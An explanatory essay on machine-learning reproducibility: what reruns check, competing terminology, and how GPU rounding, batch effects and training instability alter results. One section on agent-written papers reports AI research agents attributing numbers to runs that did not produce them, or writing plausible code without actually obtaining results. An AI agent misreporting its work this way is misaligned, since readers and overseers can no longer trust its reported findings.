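# Rerunning reported numbers versus validating the claims built on them

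## What a rerun checks and what a research claim asserts

Many scientific results are now numbers computed by a program, such as an accuracy, an error rate or a correlation. In a rerun, a checker executes the original code on the original data to see whether the same numbers appear. In a deterministic rerun, the checker also fixes every source of randomness, so the output should be identical. But researchers usually publish a number to support a claim about the world, and that claim can be false even when the paper accurately reports what the program computed.

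Suppose a machine-learning paper compares a new method, B, with an existing method, A, which serves as the baseline. The paper's author may be an AI agent, which is a language model that runs programs and works through long tasks largely on its own. The paper tests both methods on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets different groups compare their methods. This one has 500 tasks. In a single run each, B solves 33% of them and A solves 31%, and the paper concludes that B is better than A. A sceptical reader runs the paper's code and gets exactly the same percentages.

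The reader now knows that the program produces those two figures, but is about as unsure whether B is better than A as before the download.

### From code to claim

Four steps lead from the code to the conclusion: a computation, an estimate, a comparison and an interpretation.

The computation turns code and data into a number. Under B, 165 of the 500 tasks came out solved, and under A, 155.

In the estimate, that number serves as a measure of how well the method does on average, which nobody has observed directly. The result of a single run depends partly on luck, because programs of this kind use a pseudorandom generator. The number that starts the generator, called the random seed, determines choices such as a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. With another seed, B might have solved 160 tasks, or 170. The 500 tasks are also only a sample of the problems the authors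 care about.

S(m, T, s) is the score of method m on task set T in a run that starts from seed s. The paper reports S(B, T, s) = 0.33 and S(A, T, s) = 0.31 for one T and one s. The claim "B is better" means μ(B) > μ(A), where μ(m) is the average of S(m, T, s) over all the seeds and comparable task sets that the authors might have used. A deterministic rerun computes the two scores again with the same T and s, so someone who already trusted the reported scores learns nothing new about either average.

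B solved ten more tasks than A. Both methods attempted the same 500 tasks, so B's lead depends only on the tasks that one method solved and the other missed. Suppose B alone solved 55 and A alone solved 45. If the methods were equally good, each of those 100 tasks would be roughly like a fair coin toss, and B would lead by ten or more about 18% of the time.

The interpretation is an explanation of the ranking or a general rule drawn from it. For example, it might be that B wins because it makes the model check its own work, or that models in general do better when they check their work. This follows only if nothing else that matters differs between the two runs and the 500 tasks resemble the ones the rule will apply to.

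A rerun tests the computation but not the other steps that lead to a research claim. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) divides the path to a claim into outcome, analysis, interpretation and belief, and gives a real example. In 2012, Ciregan, Meier and Schmidhuber tested deep neural networks on image benchmarks, found lower error rates than people had, and concluded that such networks are competitive with humans at these tasks. Other researchers have since obtained low error rates with deep networks many times, but when Gundersen wrote, they were still arguing about whether those results meant that deep learning had reached superhuman performance.

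Gundersen concludes from this that, in general, repeating an experiment can make people more confident in the conclusion they draw from it but adds no evidence for the hypothesis behind it. Only a new and different experiment provides such evidence, and he calls this corroboration.

In laboratory science, even a literal repeat can check more than a deterministic rerun can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes several schemes for classifying repeats. In the scheme by Gómez, Juristo and Vegas, a repeat at the same site with the same people and apparatus still guards against sampling error, because a second sample might not show what the first showed by chance. A deterministic rerun draws no new sample, since its fixed seed reproduces the original run's random choices.

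The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) illustrates the difference between precision and accuracy with an archery target that has three arrows close together in the outer ring. The shots are precise but inaccurate, and an observer who cannot see the bull's eye cannot tell that they missed. Similarly, a deterministic rerun repeats the original result along with any error in it, so the match does not show that the result is correct.

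### What the rerun is still good for

Gundersen sees little if any value in rerunning the same program on the same hardware, which he says means only that "someone else pushes a button". He allows that a different computer with different supporting software introduces some variation. He seems right that an exact rerun adds little if any evidence for the hypothesis, but his judgement looks too harsh when applied to checking the literature, because the computation fails more often than an outsider might expect.

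The best-known figures come from psychology. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of wrong numbers in papers by AI research agents, describes how Nuijten and colleagues used a program called statcheck to recompute p-values from only the test statistics printed in each paper. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no effect. Nuijten and colleagues recomputed some 250,000 of these values, and around half of the papers turned out to contain one or more that didn't fit the printed statistics. A simpler test, GRIM, flags averages that are impossible for the given sample size. The same arithmetic would catch a score of 33.1% on 500 tasks, which would mean solving 165.5 tasks.

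Such tests need neither code nor data, but they can only find numbers that are inconsistent with other numbers on the page. A rerun can also catch a wrong number that is consistent with the rest, whether somebody invented it, mistyped it or copied it from a different experiment. This is reason enough for Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, to call obtaining similar results with the same code and data a necessary step in verification. That step is necessary for trusting the paper, but the claim may be true even when the rerun fails. B could be the better method even if the authors lost the settings that gave 33%.

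### Four checks and their competing names

Testing the later steps means changing something that the rerun holds fixed. From here on, four words have fixed meanings.

A rerun executes the original code on the original data. A robustness check reanalyses the same data under other reasonable choices, such as a different rule for scoring half-finished answers. In a reimplementation, somebody writes method B from the paper's description without looking at the original code, and so may notice that the code did something other than what the paper describes. A replication tests the same claim on newly collected data or in a new setting, such as 500 fresh tasks. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had AI agents rebuild social-science analyses from the papers' method descriptions. They distinguish the same four activities, following a scheme by Dreber and Johannesson.

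The wider literature has no such settled vocabulary. Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016), in *What does research reproducibility mean?*, found the language unsettled across the sciences and warned of misunderstandings when people use these terms as a surrogate for "truth". Their remedy was to put an adjective in front of the word and distinguish three kinds of reproducibility, which Grant, Wendt and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent, Open, and Reproducible Prevention Science*, restate as follows:

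- Methods reproducibility is the ability to carry out the same procedures on the same data and get the same results.
- Results reproducibility is the ability to get corroborating results from a new, independent dataset with the same procedures.
- Inferential reproducibility is the ability to draw qualitatively similar conclusions, either from an independent replication or from a reanalysis of the original data.

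The sceptical reader's rerun shows methods reproducibility but not the other two kinds. The definitions vary slightly between fields. *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) adapts the scheme to machine learning and counts a result as reproducible when a reimplementation gives statistically similar values. Its definition doesn't mention new data.

The National Academies' committee defines reproducibility as "obtaining consistent results using the same input data", along with the same computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. It uses a third term, generalizability, for consistent results in other contexts or populations.

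The committee derived its definitions from four questions about a result. Reproducibility covers whether the data and analysis are laid out clearly enough for someone to check, and whether they support the result. Replicability covers whether the result appears again in the same study context, and whether it appears in a broader set of contexts. The question of support sounds like one about reasoning, but the committee equates it with recomputing the result from the available code and data. In the running example, the recomputation succeeds perfectly, but a lead of ten tasks in one pair of runs still gives weak support to "B is better".

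| Check | Code | Data | Nearest term in Goodman and colleagues | Nearest term in the National Academies' report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | the authors' | the authors' | methods reproducibility | reproducibility |
| Robustness check | changed where the analysis changes | the authors' | inferential reproducibility | none |
| Reimplementation | new | the authors' | methods or results reproducibility, depending on the field | none |
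| Replication | either | new | results or inferential reproducibility | replicability |

Robustness checks and reimplementations fit neither of the committee's two terms, because its definition of reproducibility requires the same code and conditions of analysis, while its definition of replicability requires new data. Snelleman, Hoos and Gundersen (2026), in *The cost of reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, call this definition of reproducibility overly strict and also object to equating reproducibility with re-computation. They prefer Gundersen's definition, under which independent investigators reproduce a study when they follow its documentation and draw the same conclusions. If a second team found 34% for B and 31.5% for A and again concluded that B was ahead, the study would count as reproduced although neither number matched. This definition rightly emphasizes the conclusion.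 Even so, an exact rerun doesn't validate that conclusion, because a checker who starts from identical outputs can repeat the original reasoning word for word, including any mistake in it.

Other communities have used these words with the opposite meanings. When the Association for Computing Machinery introduced badges for articles in 2016, it used "replicability" for work with the original authors' code and data, and "reproducibility" for work with newly made materials. Drummond, quoted in Gundersen's survey of definitions, wrote in 2009 that "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." Much of computational science and the social sciences used the terms the other way round. Snelleman and colleagues cite a survey of machine-learning research in which 45% of the papers used reproducibility, repeatability and replicability interchangeably. "We replicated the result" can therefore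 mean an hour of computing or a year of collecting data, so a reader has to look at what the researchers did.

### When agents write the papers

Scientific papers were already being published faster than readers could keep up before AI agents began contributing. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, put the world's output at more than three million publications a year, after growth of 5.6% a year from 2016 to 2022, and add that reviewing papers requires more and more expertise. Generative AI now automates part of the writing.

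A rerun is the obvious response, since a machine can do most of it. *Reproducible image handling and analysis*, a commentary on how scientists process images, holds that methods reproducibility is the only kind that anyone can feasibly verify before publication. But a rerun doesn't filter out false claims based on correctly reported numbers. If an agent produced a hundred papers like the one about A and B, and the new method was no better than the baseline in any of them, the coin-toss figures above imply that around 18 would still show a lead of ten tasks or more. All 100 papers would pass a deterministic rerun, so an editor who took a pass as a sign that the claim was sound would publish those 18 false claims as verified.

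Agents also make the computation less trustworthy. *Beyond fabrication* is about misattributed numbers, which did not come from the run that supposedly produced them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that an agent's code may run without errors but implement the wrong algorithm. A rerun can expose a misattributed number, but it doesn't reveal that the algorithm is wrong because the same code reproduces the same output.

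Even rerunning the reported numbers is often impractical. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, finds that 83% of them release their code but only 38% release seeds and execution traces, the logs of what a program did as it ran. Without those, an outsider who gets 32% where the paper has 33% cannot easily tell whether the difference is harmless or an error. The survey also notes that the final repository can be the same whether an agent actually obtained the number or only wrote plausible code.

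Checking a claim takes people who know the subject, and their time is scarcer than computing time. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system of AI agents that carries out research and writes it up, defines validation as finding out whether a paper's claims are true. For one astrophysics paper, the Denario team read the text in detail and wrote code to reproduce the figures and claims, and an expert obtained very similar correlations. This was much more than a rerun and close to a reimplementation. If the new code used the same data, however, a flaw in the data would have affected both analyses. The team also asked experts to score papers from 0 to 10 for quality, and describes those scores as highly subjective.

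## Why the same program can give different numbers on a GPU

Suppose the sceptical reader reruns method B with the authors' code, data, settings and seed, and gets 32% where the paper has 33%. This can happen even if neither side made a mistake. Most machine-learning programs run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once, and two runs can differ even when everything the user sets is the same. This is called nondeterminism. The differences start with rounding in the last digits of intermediate results and can grow until B solves a task in one run and fails it in the next.

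### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. A machine that keeps three digits would add 1,230 and 4 to get 1,234, then round the result to 1,230. Adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If the machine added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it would round to 1,240. Floating-point addition, unlike ordinary addition, is therefore not associative, which means that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

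In the September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab adds eight numbers (1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders. The true total is zero, but the computer returns 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

How much the order matters depends on how many digits the format keeps. The traditional choice is FP32, which uses 32 bits per number. Language models now mostly run in FP16 or BF16, 16-bit formats that take half the memory. BF16 covers the same range of sizes as FP32 but has fewer digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares BF16 with FP32 by adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders. For the same sum, the effect of order in FP16 is smaller than in BF16 and larger than in FP32.

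| Format | Bits for the digits after the leading 1 | Gap between 1 and the next number | (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0039 | 1.0049 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1.0078 | 1 |

The BF16 row is easy to check by hand. BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is just past the middle of the gap and rounds up to 1.0078. If the small numbers are instead added to 1 one at a time, 1.0016 rounds down to 1 and then so does 1.0027, so the two results differ by almost 0.8%.

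FP32 is safer, but the order of addition can still change the final bits, as it does when Yuan and colleagues add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

### How a GPU divides a sum

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them. A GPU divides this work among its cores to finish quickly, and the way it does so determines the order of the additions.

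On the three-digit machine, the result of 1,230 + 4 + 4 + 4 depends on how the additions are grouped. A single core adding from left to right gets 1,230, because every step rounds back to that number. With two cores, one adds 1,230 and 4 and stores 1,230, while the other adds 4 and 4 and stores 8. Adding the two stored results gives 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

That difference can change the result between runs if the GPU divides the sum differently or combines the parts in a different order. With atomic addition, the order can change because each core adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, and the cores may finish in a different order each time. The hardware ensures that no part gets lost, but it doesn't fix the order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an alternative in which, for a sum of 100 numbers, five cores add 20 numbers each and the program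 then combines the five subtotals in a fixed order. This keeps most of the speed and gives the same result every time.

*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) compares atomic operations with deterministic replacements on GPUs. It notes that researchers have sometimes found deep learning to be extremely sensitive to the order of additions.

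Even without atomics, the order of additions depends on the kernel, the small GPU program that carries out one operation. Several kernels can multiply the same two matrices. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), they differ in the size of the blocks they work on, the number of running totals they keep and whether they split long sums between cores. Standard libraries choose a kernel using rules that depend on the matrix shapes and the type of GPU. One GPU will therefore usually repeat its own result exactly, but a different type may use a different kernel.

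The circuits also differ between GPU generations. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in a single operation. These cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value, and the number of digits they carry internally varies by generation. NVIDIA does not officially document this behaviour, but researchers have observed its effects on several generations of chips. A reader with a newer GPU may therefore not get a bitwise match (agreement in every bit), even with identical software.

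The number of GPUs matters for a similar reason. Large models often run on several GPUs, which each compute part of a sum and then combine the parts, so four GPUs group the additions differently from two.

### Server load and batch invariance

Sending the same prompt twice to the same language model service can produce different text, even at temperature 0. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding. This case of nondeterminism puzzles people most because greedy decoding should involve no chance.

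Rounded numbers and many parallel threads are not enough to make a GPU calculation's result vary. In a counterexample from Thinking Machines Lab, a short program used both to multiply the same pair of 2,048 × 2,048 matrices 1,000 times in BF16, and every result was identical to the last bit. The usual explanation for varying results is that parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation from a paper by Yuan and colleagues as an example of a hypothesis that misses the main cause.

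The post then argues that a language model's forward pass, the computation that leads from the prompt to the next token, typically contains no atomic addition. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to work on its own. When there aren't, most libraries now combine subtotals in a fixed order.

A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size depends on how busy the server is. Mathematically, the rest of the batch should not affect a prompt's output, because the model handles each request separately. A kernel is batch-invariant if its output for one input does not depend on which or how many other inputs it processes at the same time. Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant, so the same prompt can give different numbers in different batches.

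For speed, GPU libraries multiply matrices differently depending on the batch size. With a large batch, the result matrix divides into enough blocks to keep every core busy, and each core can compute all the sums in its own block from start to finish. With a small batch, there are fewer blocks than cores. For instance, a 1,024 × 1,024 result divided into 128 × 128 blocks occupies only 64 cores, which leaves part of a modern GPU idle. Fast libraries then split each sum between several cores or switch to a different tensor-core instruction. Either change alters the order of additions, and therefore the rounding.

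Code from Thinking Machines Lab shows the effect. It multiplies a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplies 2,048 rows including that one by the same matrix, and compares the two results for the shared row. They differ by as much as 1,669.25. The difference is this large mainly because the inputs run from −1,000 to 1,000, so running totals can reach about a billion. The discrepancy is around two parts in a million relative to those totals. Rerunning the script on the same set-up gives exactly the same discrepancy, so each multiplication is deterministic on its own.

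Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, adds a complication because its sums run over the length of the text, and servers often process a text in pieces. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. A text of 128 tokens processed all at once fills four blocks. If the server has already processed and stored 80 of those tokens, and the kernel treats them separately from the 48 new ones, the text takes up five blocks, three for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. The additions are then grouped differently even though the text is the same.

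Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that the server can be deterministic if the input is the entire batch, while a user who sends the same prompt twice still gets different answers. The user sees only their own prompt and can't control the others. For checking a paper, the user's view seems the right one, because papers don't record the other prompts in the batch.

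Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. They first differed at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 texts must therefore have resulted from later differences among the 992 that continued with "Queens, New York".

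The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which ran more slowly, and repeated the test. All 1,000 texts were identical.

This is strong evidence about the cause because one targeted change removed all the variation, but it covers only one model and one prompt. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from separate experiments. It found that software and input shapes fully determine the order of addition in most kernels. The one exception it found was atomic addition in certain kernels that convert compressed integer weights back into floating-point numbers. The output of a compressed model that uses those kernels could vary even on an otherwise idle machine.

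*Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports batch-dependent results from models that generate images too, and Thinking Machines Lab expects them from servers that run on ordinary processors or on TPUs, Google's AI chips. People who run a model on their own hardware with common open-source serving software also get them.

### From a near-tie to a different answer

Most rounding differences don't change the generated text, because the most probable token usually leads by a wide margin and a shift in the fourth digit doesn't change the ranking. But *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which ran each of its configurations 50 times, always on a single GPU, found that token probabilities can differ between runs even when the text stays the same. Comparing only the final texts therefore underestimates how often the computation differs.

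The text changes when two tokens have almost the same probability. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two BF16 responses to the same question that were identical up to one token. At that token, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one response, so greedy decoding chose "know". In the other, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have".

Arithmetic suggests that a single rounding step was enough to account for the gap of almost six points. A model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score, so the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. Dividing 49.75 by 43.91 gives 1.133, which is e^0.125. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If both scores were in that range, "know" led by one step, the smallest difference BF16 can express there, in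 the first response, and a one-step change in either score made them equal.

The responses then diverge because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. "Know" and "have" lead to different sentences, and then perhaps to different approaches to the problem. These differences can grow especially large in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In these experiments, they could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. Yuan and colleagues also found many near-ties in the output of reasoning models, where the top two tokens had very similar probabilities.

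A changed word sometimes changes the final answer, though the model may write "that" instead of "the" and still reach the right one. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on two A100 GPUs in BF16. It solved 14 of 30 competition problems with a batch size of 16, but 11 with a batch size of 32.

### Twelve configurations, four models

That comparison comes from a larger experiment in which Yuan and colleagues measured how much benchmark scores change when only the hardware and batch size vary. They tested two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models, all with seven or eight billion parameters. The 12 configurations combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs at a time, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They used greedy decoding throughout, so each model should have had the same score on a given benchmark in every configuration.

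The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 consists of problems from a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, and MATH500 contains 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
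| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.33 points, and the standard deviation of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems. If a model had an independent 45% chance of solving each problem, its score would have a standard deviation of about 9.1 points. For this model, changing the configuration therefore seems to vary the score roughly as much as drawing all 30 results afresh. The 9.15-point estimate is shaky, since the standard deviation was 5.44 points across the six configurations with A100s and 13.47 across the three with four L40S GPUs.

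On MATH500 the spread is much smaller in percentage points, because gains and losses across 500 problems largely cancel out, but in BF16 it is still between four and eight problems. The running example also has 500 tasks, so if B's score varied as much as these models' scores did, a rerun that solved 160 tasks instead of 165 would be ordinary.

The FP32 columns show how much of this variation comes from rounding. In BF16, the Qwen-based reasoning model's 12 responses diverged on every AIME'24 problem, after 46 tokens on average. In FP16 they also diverged on every problem, but after about 430 tokens, and in FP32 they never diverged. Higher precision doesn't remove the cause, however. On the hardest set of programming problems in the study, the same model's FP32 responses still diverged on 24% of problems, though the effect on accuracy was small. No single hardware setting explained the divergence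 either. Going from two GPUs to four generally made token probabilities less stable on the L40S, but often made them slightly more stable on the A100.

Yuan and colleagues didn't test models above 8 billion parameters, and they acknowledge that models beyond 70 billion might behave differently. In the Feynman test, a much larger model's text also diverged, but the test didn't measure accuracy.

The experiment also shows why a repeatable score may still mislead. In FP32, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 13 of the 30 AIME'24 problems, or 43.3%, in all six A100 configurations. When Yuan and colleagues let the model choose tokens partly at random, at temperature 0.7, and averaged 64 runs, its FP32 accuracy was between 53% and 56%. Neither figure is wrong, because they measure two ways of using the same model. But anyone who took the repeatable 43.3% as the measure of what the model can do would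 underestimate it by about 11 points.

Joshi and colleagues argue from results like these that bit-for-bit determinism should not be the default aim, because a language model defines a range of possible outputs and a single fixed answer hides that range. They would rather see stable distributions, meaning the same frequencies of success and failure on any hardware, even if individual answers differ. This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy run, but a weaker one against deterministic kernels, since researchers using them can still sample as many different answers as they like by changing the seed. Joshi and colleagues also grant that exact repetition is very valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits.

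### Training passes rounding errors on

A finished model's weights stay fixed during use, so a rounding error can affect only the text being generated. During training, the program computes a gradient at each step and uses it to adjust every weight. A rounding error in one step therefore changes the weights that the next step starts from, and a training run may have many thousands of steps.

During training, atomic addition can change the numbers, but server load doesn't, because researchers usually fix the batch size in advance. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the backward pass of FlashAttention, a standard routine that computes the gradients for attention, is the only common language-model operation that slows down much without atomic addition. *DASH* (2026) ran this kind of backward pass ten times on identical inputs. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049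 with nondeterministic kernels, depending on which tokens could attend to which, and was zero with deterministic kernels. *FoldAttention* (2026) tested a range of input shapes, and nondeterministic kernels repeated their results exactly on at most 8% of them. With its own deterministic kernel, three 2,000-step training runs ended with weights identical to the last bit.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, showed that deviations in the fourth decimal place can matter as much as the starting weights. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, 100 times for each source of variation while holding the other sources fixed. One source was cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, whose nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by only 0.003% in one test.

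Changing the random starting weights gave a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points in accuracy. The nondeterminism of cuDNN alone gave 0.22 points, and all sources together gave 0.26. Average accuracy was around 90%, so the overall score varied little. But pairs of models from the cuDNN runs disagreed on 10.5% of the test images, almost the same as pairs with different starting weights.

To find out why, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They trained two models with every source of randomness fixed, and changed one weight in one of them by a single bit, which is like changing −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

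| Stage of training | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the other | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 25.74% | 25.56% | 0.18 |
| After 2 epochs | 33.45% | 31.12% | 2.33 |
| After 3 epochs | 41.27% | 30.85% | 10.42 |
| After all 500 epochs | 90.12% | 90.0% | 0.12 |

The gap in accuracy between the two runs opened quickly and then almost closed, but the runs produced different models. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-bit change in 100 runs, the standard deviation was 0.21 points and pairs of models disagreed on 10.6% of images. Many unrelated sources had the same effect because any change to the weights, however small, sets off the same divergence. The instability comes from the network's layers. A one-bit change altered no test-set predictions in linear models, which have no hidden layer, but adding a single hidden layer brought the instability back.

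Later work confirms the main finding. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) repeated the experiment with short training runs and found that two runs that differed by a slight change to one weight disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions. Earlier changes had larger effects. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that extremely small disturbances at the start of training reliably make two runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues.

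Summers and Dinneen had seen a slower decline. In their experiments, runs that were identical for the first 50 epochs ended up almost as far apart in accuracy as runs that varied from the beginning. The two results may be compatible, because Summers and Dinneen left the source of variation on until the end of training and measured the spread in accuracy, whereas Kwok and colleagues compared the networks' weights and internal activity.

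These differences can have little effect on a model's overall accuracy. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers with every seed fixed, so that only the hardware and software could cause differences. Across ten runs of a common network on CIFAR-10, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on each of three types of GPU. For a larger network on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, the standard deviation was 0.05 points.

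Accuracy on individual categories, however, varied much more than overall accuracy. In a dataset of faces, the results for men and for older people were the least stable, because those groups had few examples of the feature the model was learning to detect. Only 1,387 of about 163,000 images showed men with that feature. Rounding noise might therefore undermine a claim that a model treats two groups equally, even if it has little effect on a claim about average accuracy.

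In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring program rewards the good ones, and training makes them more likely. Usually, one program runs the model to write the answers and another updates its weights, and the two programs round differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a large gap between the probabilities the two programs compute for the same tokens. This gap violates the training method's assumption that the answers come from exactly the model it is updating.

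Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect of the mismatch between the two programs by training an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With no correction, the reward collapsed partway through. When the company made the programs agree to the last bit, training went smoothly. It also went smoothly with a standard statistical correction instead, so preventing the collapse did not require bitwise agreement.

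## How exact reruns are made, and what a match or a mismatch shows

To get a bitwise match, a checker has to remove every difference that could change a random choice or the rounding of a sum. Most of this is record-keeping, which takes little work if the authors did it at the time of the experiment. Removing the differences that come from the GPU's own arithmetic slows the run, uses more memory or requires particular hardware.

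### What the checker has to hold fixed

| What to fix | How to fix it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Record the exact version, including edits that the authors made only on their own machine | Almost nothing |
| Data and model weights | Keep the files, with checksums that change if a single bit changes | Storage |
| Libraries | Keep a container image, a frozen copy of the software environment | Storage, and upkeep as machines change |
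| Seeds | Set and record the seed of every random generator in the program | Almost nothing |
| Operations | Replace nondeterministic operations with deterministic ones | Some speed |
| Batch effects | Run the model with batch-invariant kernels | Roughly a quarter to a half more running time in the tests below |
| Hardware | Use the same type and number of GPUs | Access to those GPUs |

Files alone may not show how a model's output became a score. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running and testing such models, therefore lists further items that a complete release should contain, including the raw prompts and outputs, the scoring program's version and the score for each item. With the item scores and outputs, a checker who gets 164 solved tasks instead of 165 can find the task whose result changed and read both answers.

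An exact rerun may be impossible if a paper used a company's hosted model, however careful its authors were. They can't supply the most important file, the model itself, and Joshi and colleagues point out that the company may replace the model without changing its name. OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs. It lets them set a seed and returns a "fingerprint" that helps them notice changes to its systems, but it promises only "mostly consistent" behaviour.

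Some fixes inside the program add almost no work. Programs that find objects in photographs propose many overlapping boxes, then discard duplicates. The order of the proposals can affect which boxes remain. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) reports that sorting the proposals before discarding duplicates removes this difference with negligible extra work.

### The price of deterministic arithmetic

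Batch-invariant kernels take more computing time. Soon after Thinking Machines Lab published its kernels, the developers of SGLang, open-source software that runs language models on a server, added a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes this mode.

Exact reruns required new kernels and also a server that no longer cut texts in unpredictable places. Suppose the server processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time and receives two texts of 6,000 tokens each, and the attention kernel works in blocks of 2,048 tokens. Normally the server takes the whole first text and fills the remaining space with 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second text's second block after 144 tokens. If the first text had been shorter, the cut would have fallen elsewhere and the additions would have been grouped differently. In deterministic mode,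 the server cuts only at multiples of 2,048, so it takes just the first block of the second text and leaves the second block whole for the next round.

The developers tested both modes on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. In normal mode, one prompt sent in batches of different sizes produced three or four distinct outputs in 50 trials, depending on the program that computed attention. A harder test, with prompts cut from the same long text, produced as many as 18. In deterministic mode, every test produced one output.

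They then timed 256 requests in both modes. The table shows how much longer the deterministic mode took with each of three attention programs.

| Attention program | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 4,096 in, 4,096 out | 8,192 in, 8,192 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 42.6% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
| FlashAttention 3 | 27.2% | 30.2% | 35.7% |
| Triton | 55.1% | 44.6% | 44.8% |

The headline 34.35% slowdown is the average of the first two rows. At that rate, an evaluation that normally takes ten hours takes about thirteen and a half. Triton's average is about 48%. LMSYS compares its figure with the 61.5% Thinking Machines Lab reported, although the two measured different workloads. The LMSYS figures are the developers' own measurements, on one small model and one GPU. At the time of the post, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the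 network, and it needed further changes to run a model split across more than two GPUs.

Training needs more settings. To make reinforcement learning repeatable, the developers went back to an older version of FlashAttention that has a deterministic backward pass, made the GPUs always combine their sums in the same way, and set the PyTorch library to stop with an error at any nondeterministic operation. Two training runs of Qwen3-8B then produced identical curves. Yuan and colleagues warn that the PyTorch setting doesn't guarantee identical results in practice. One reason is probably that it doesn't make operations batch-invariant.

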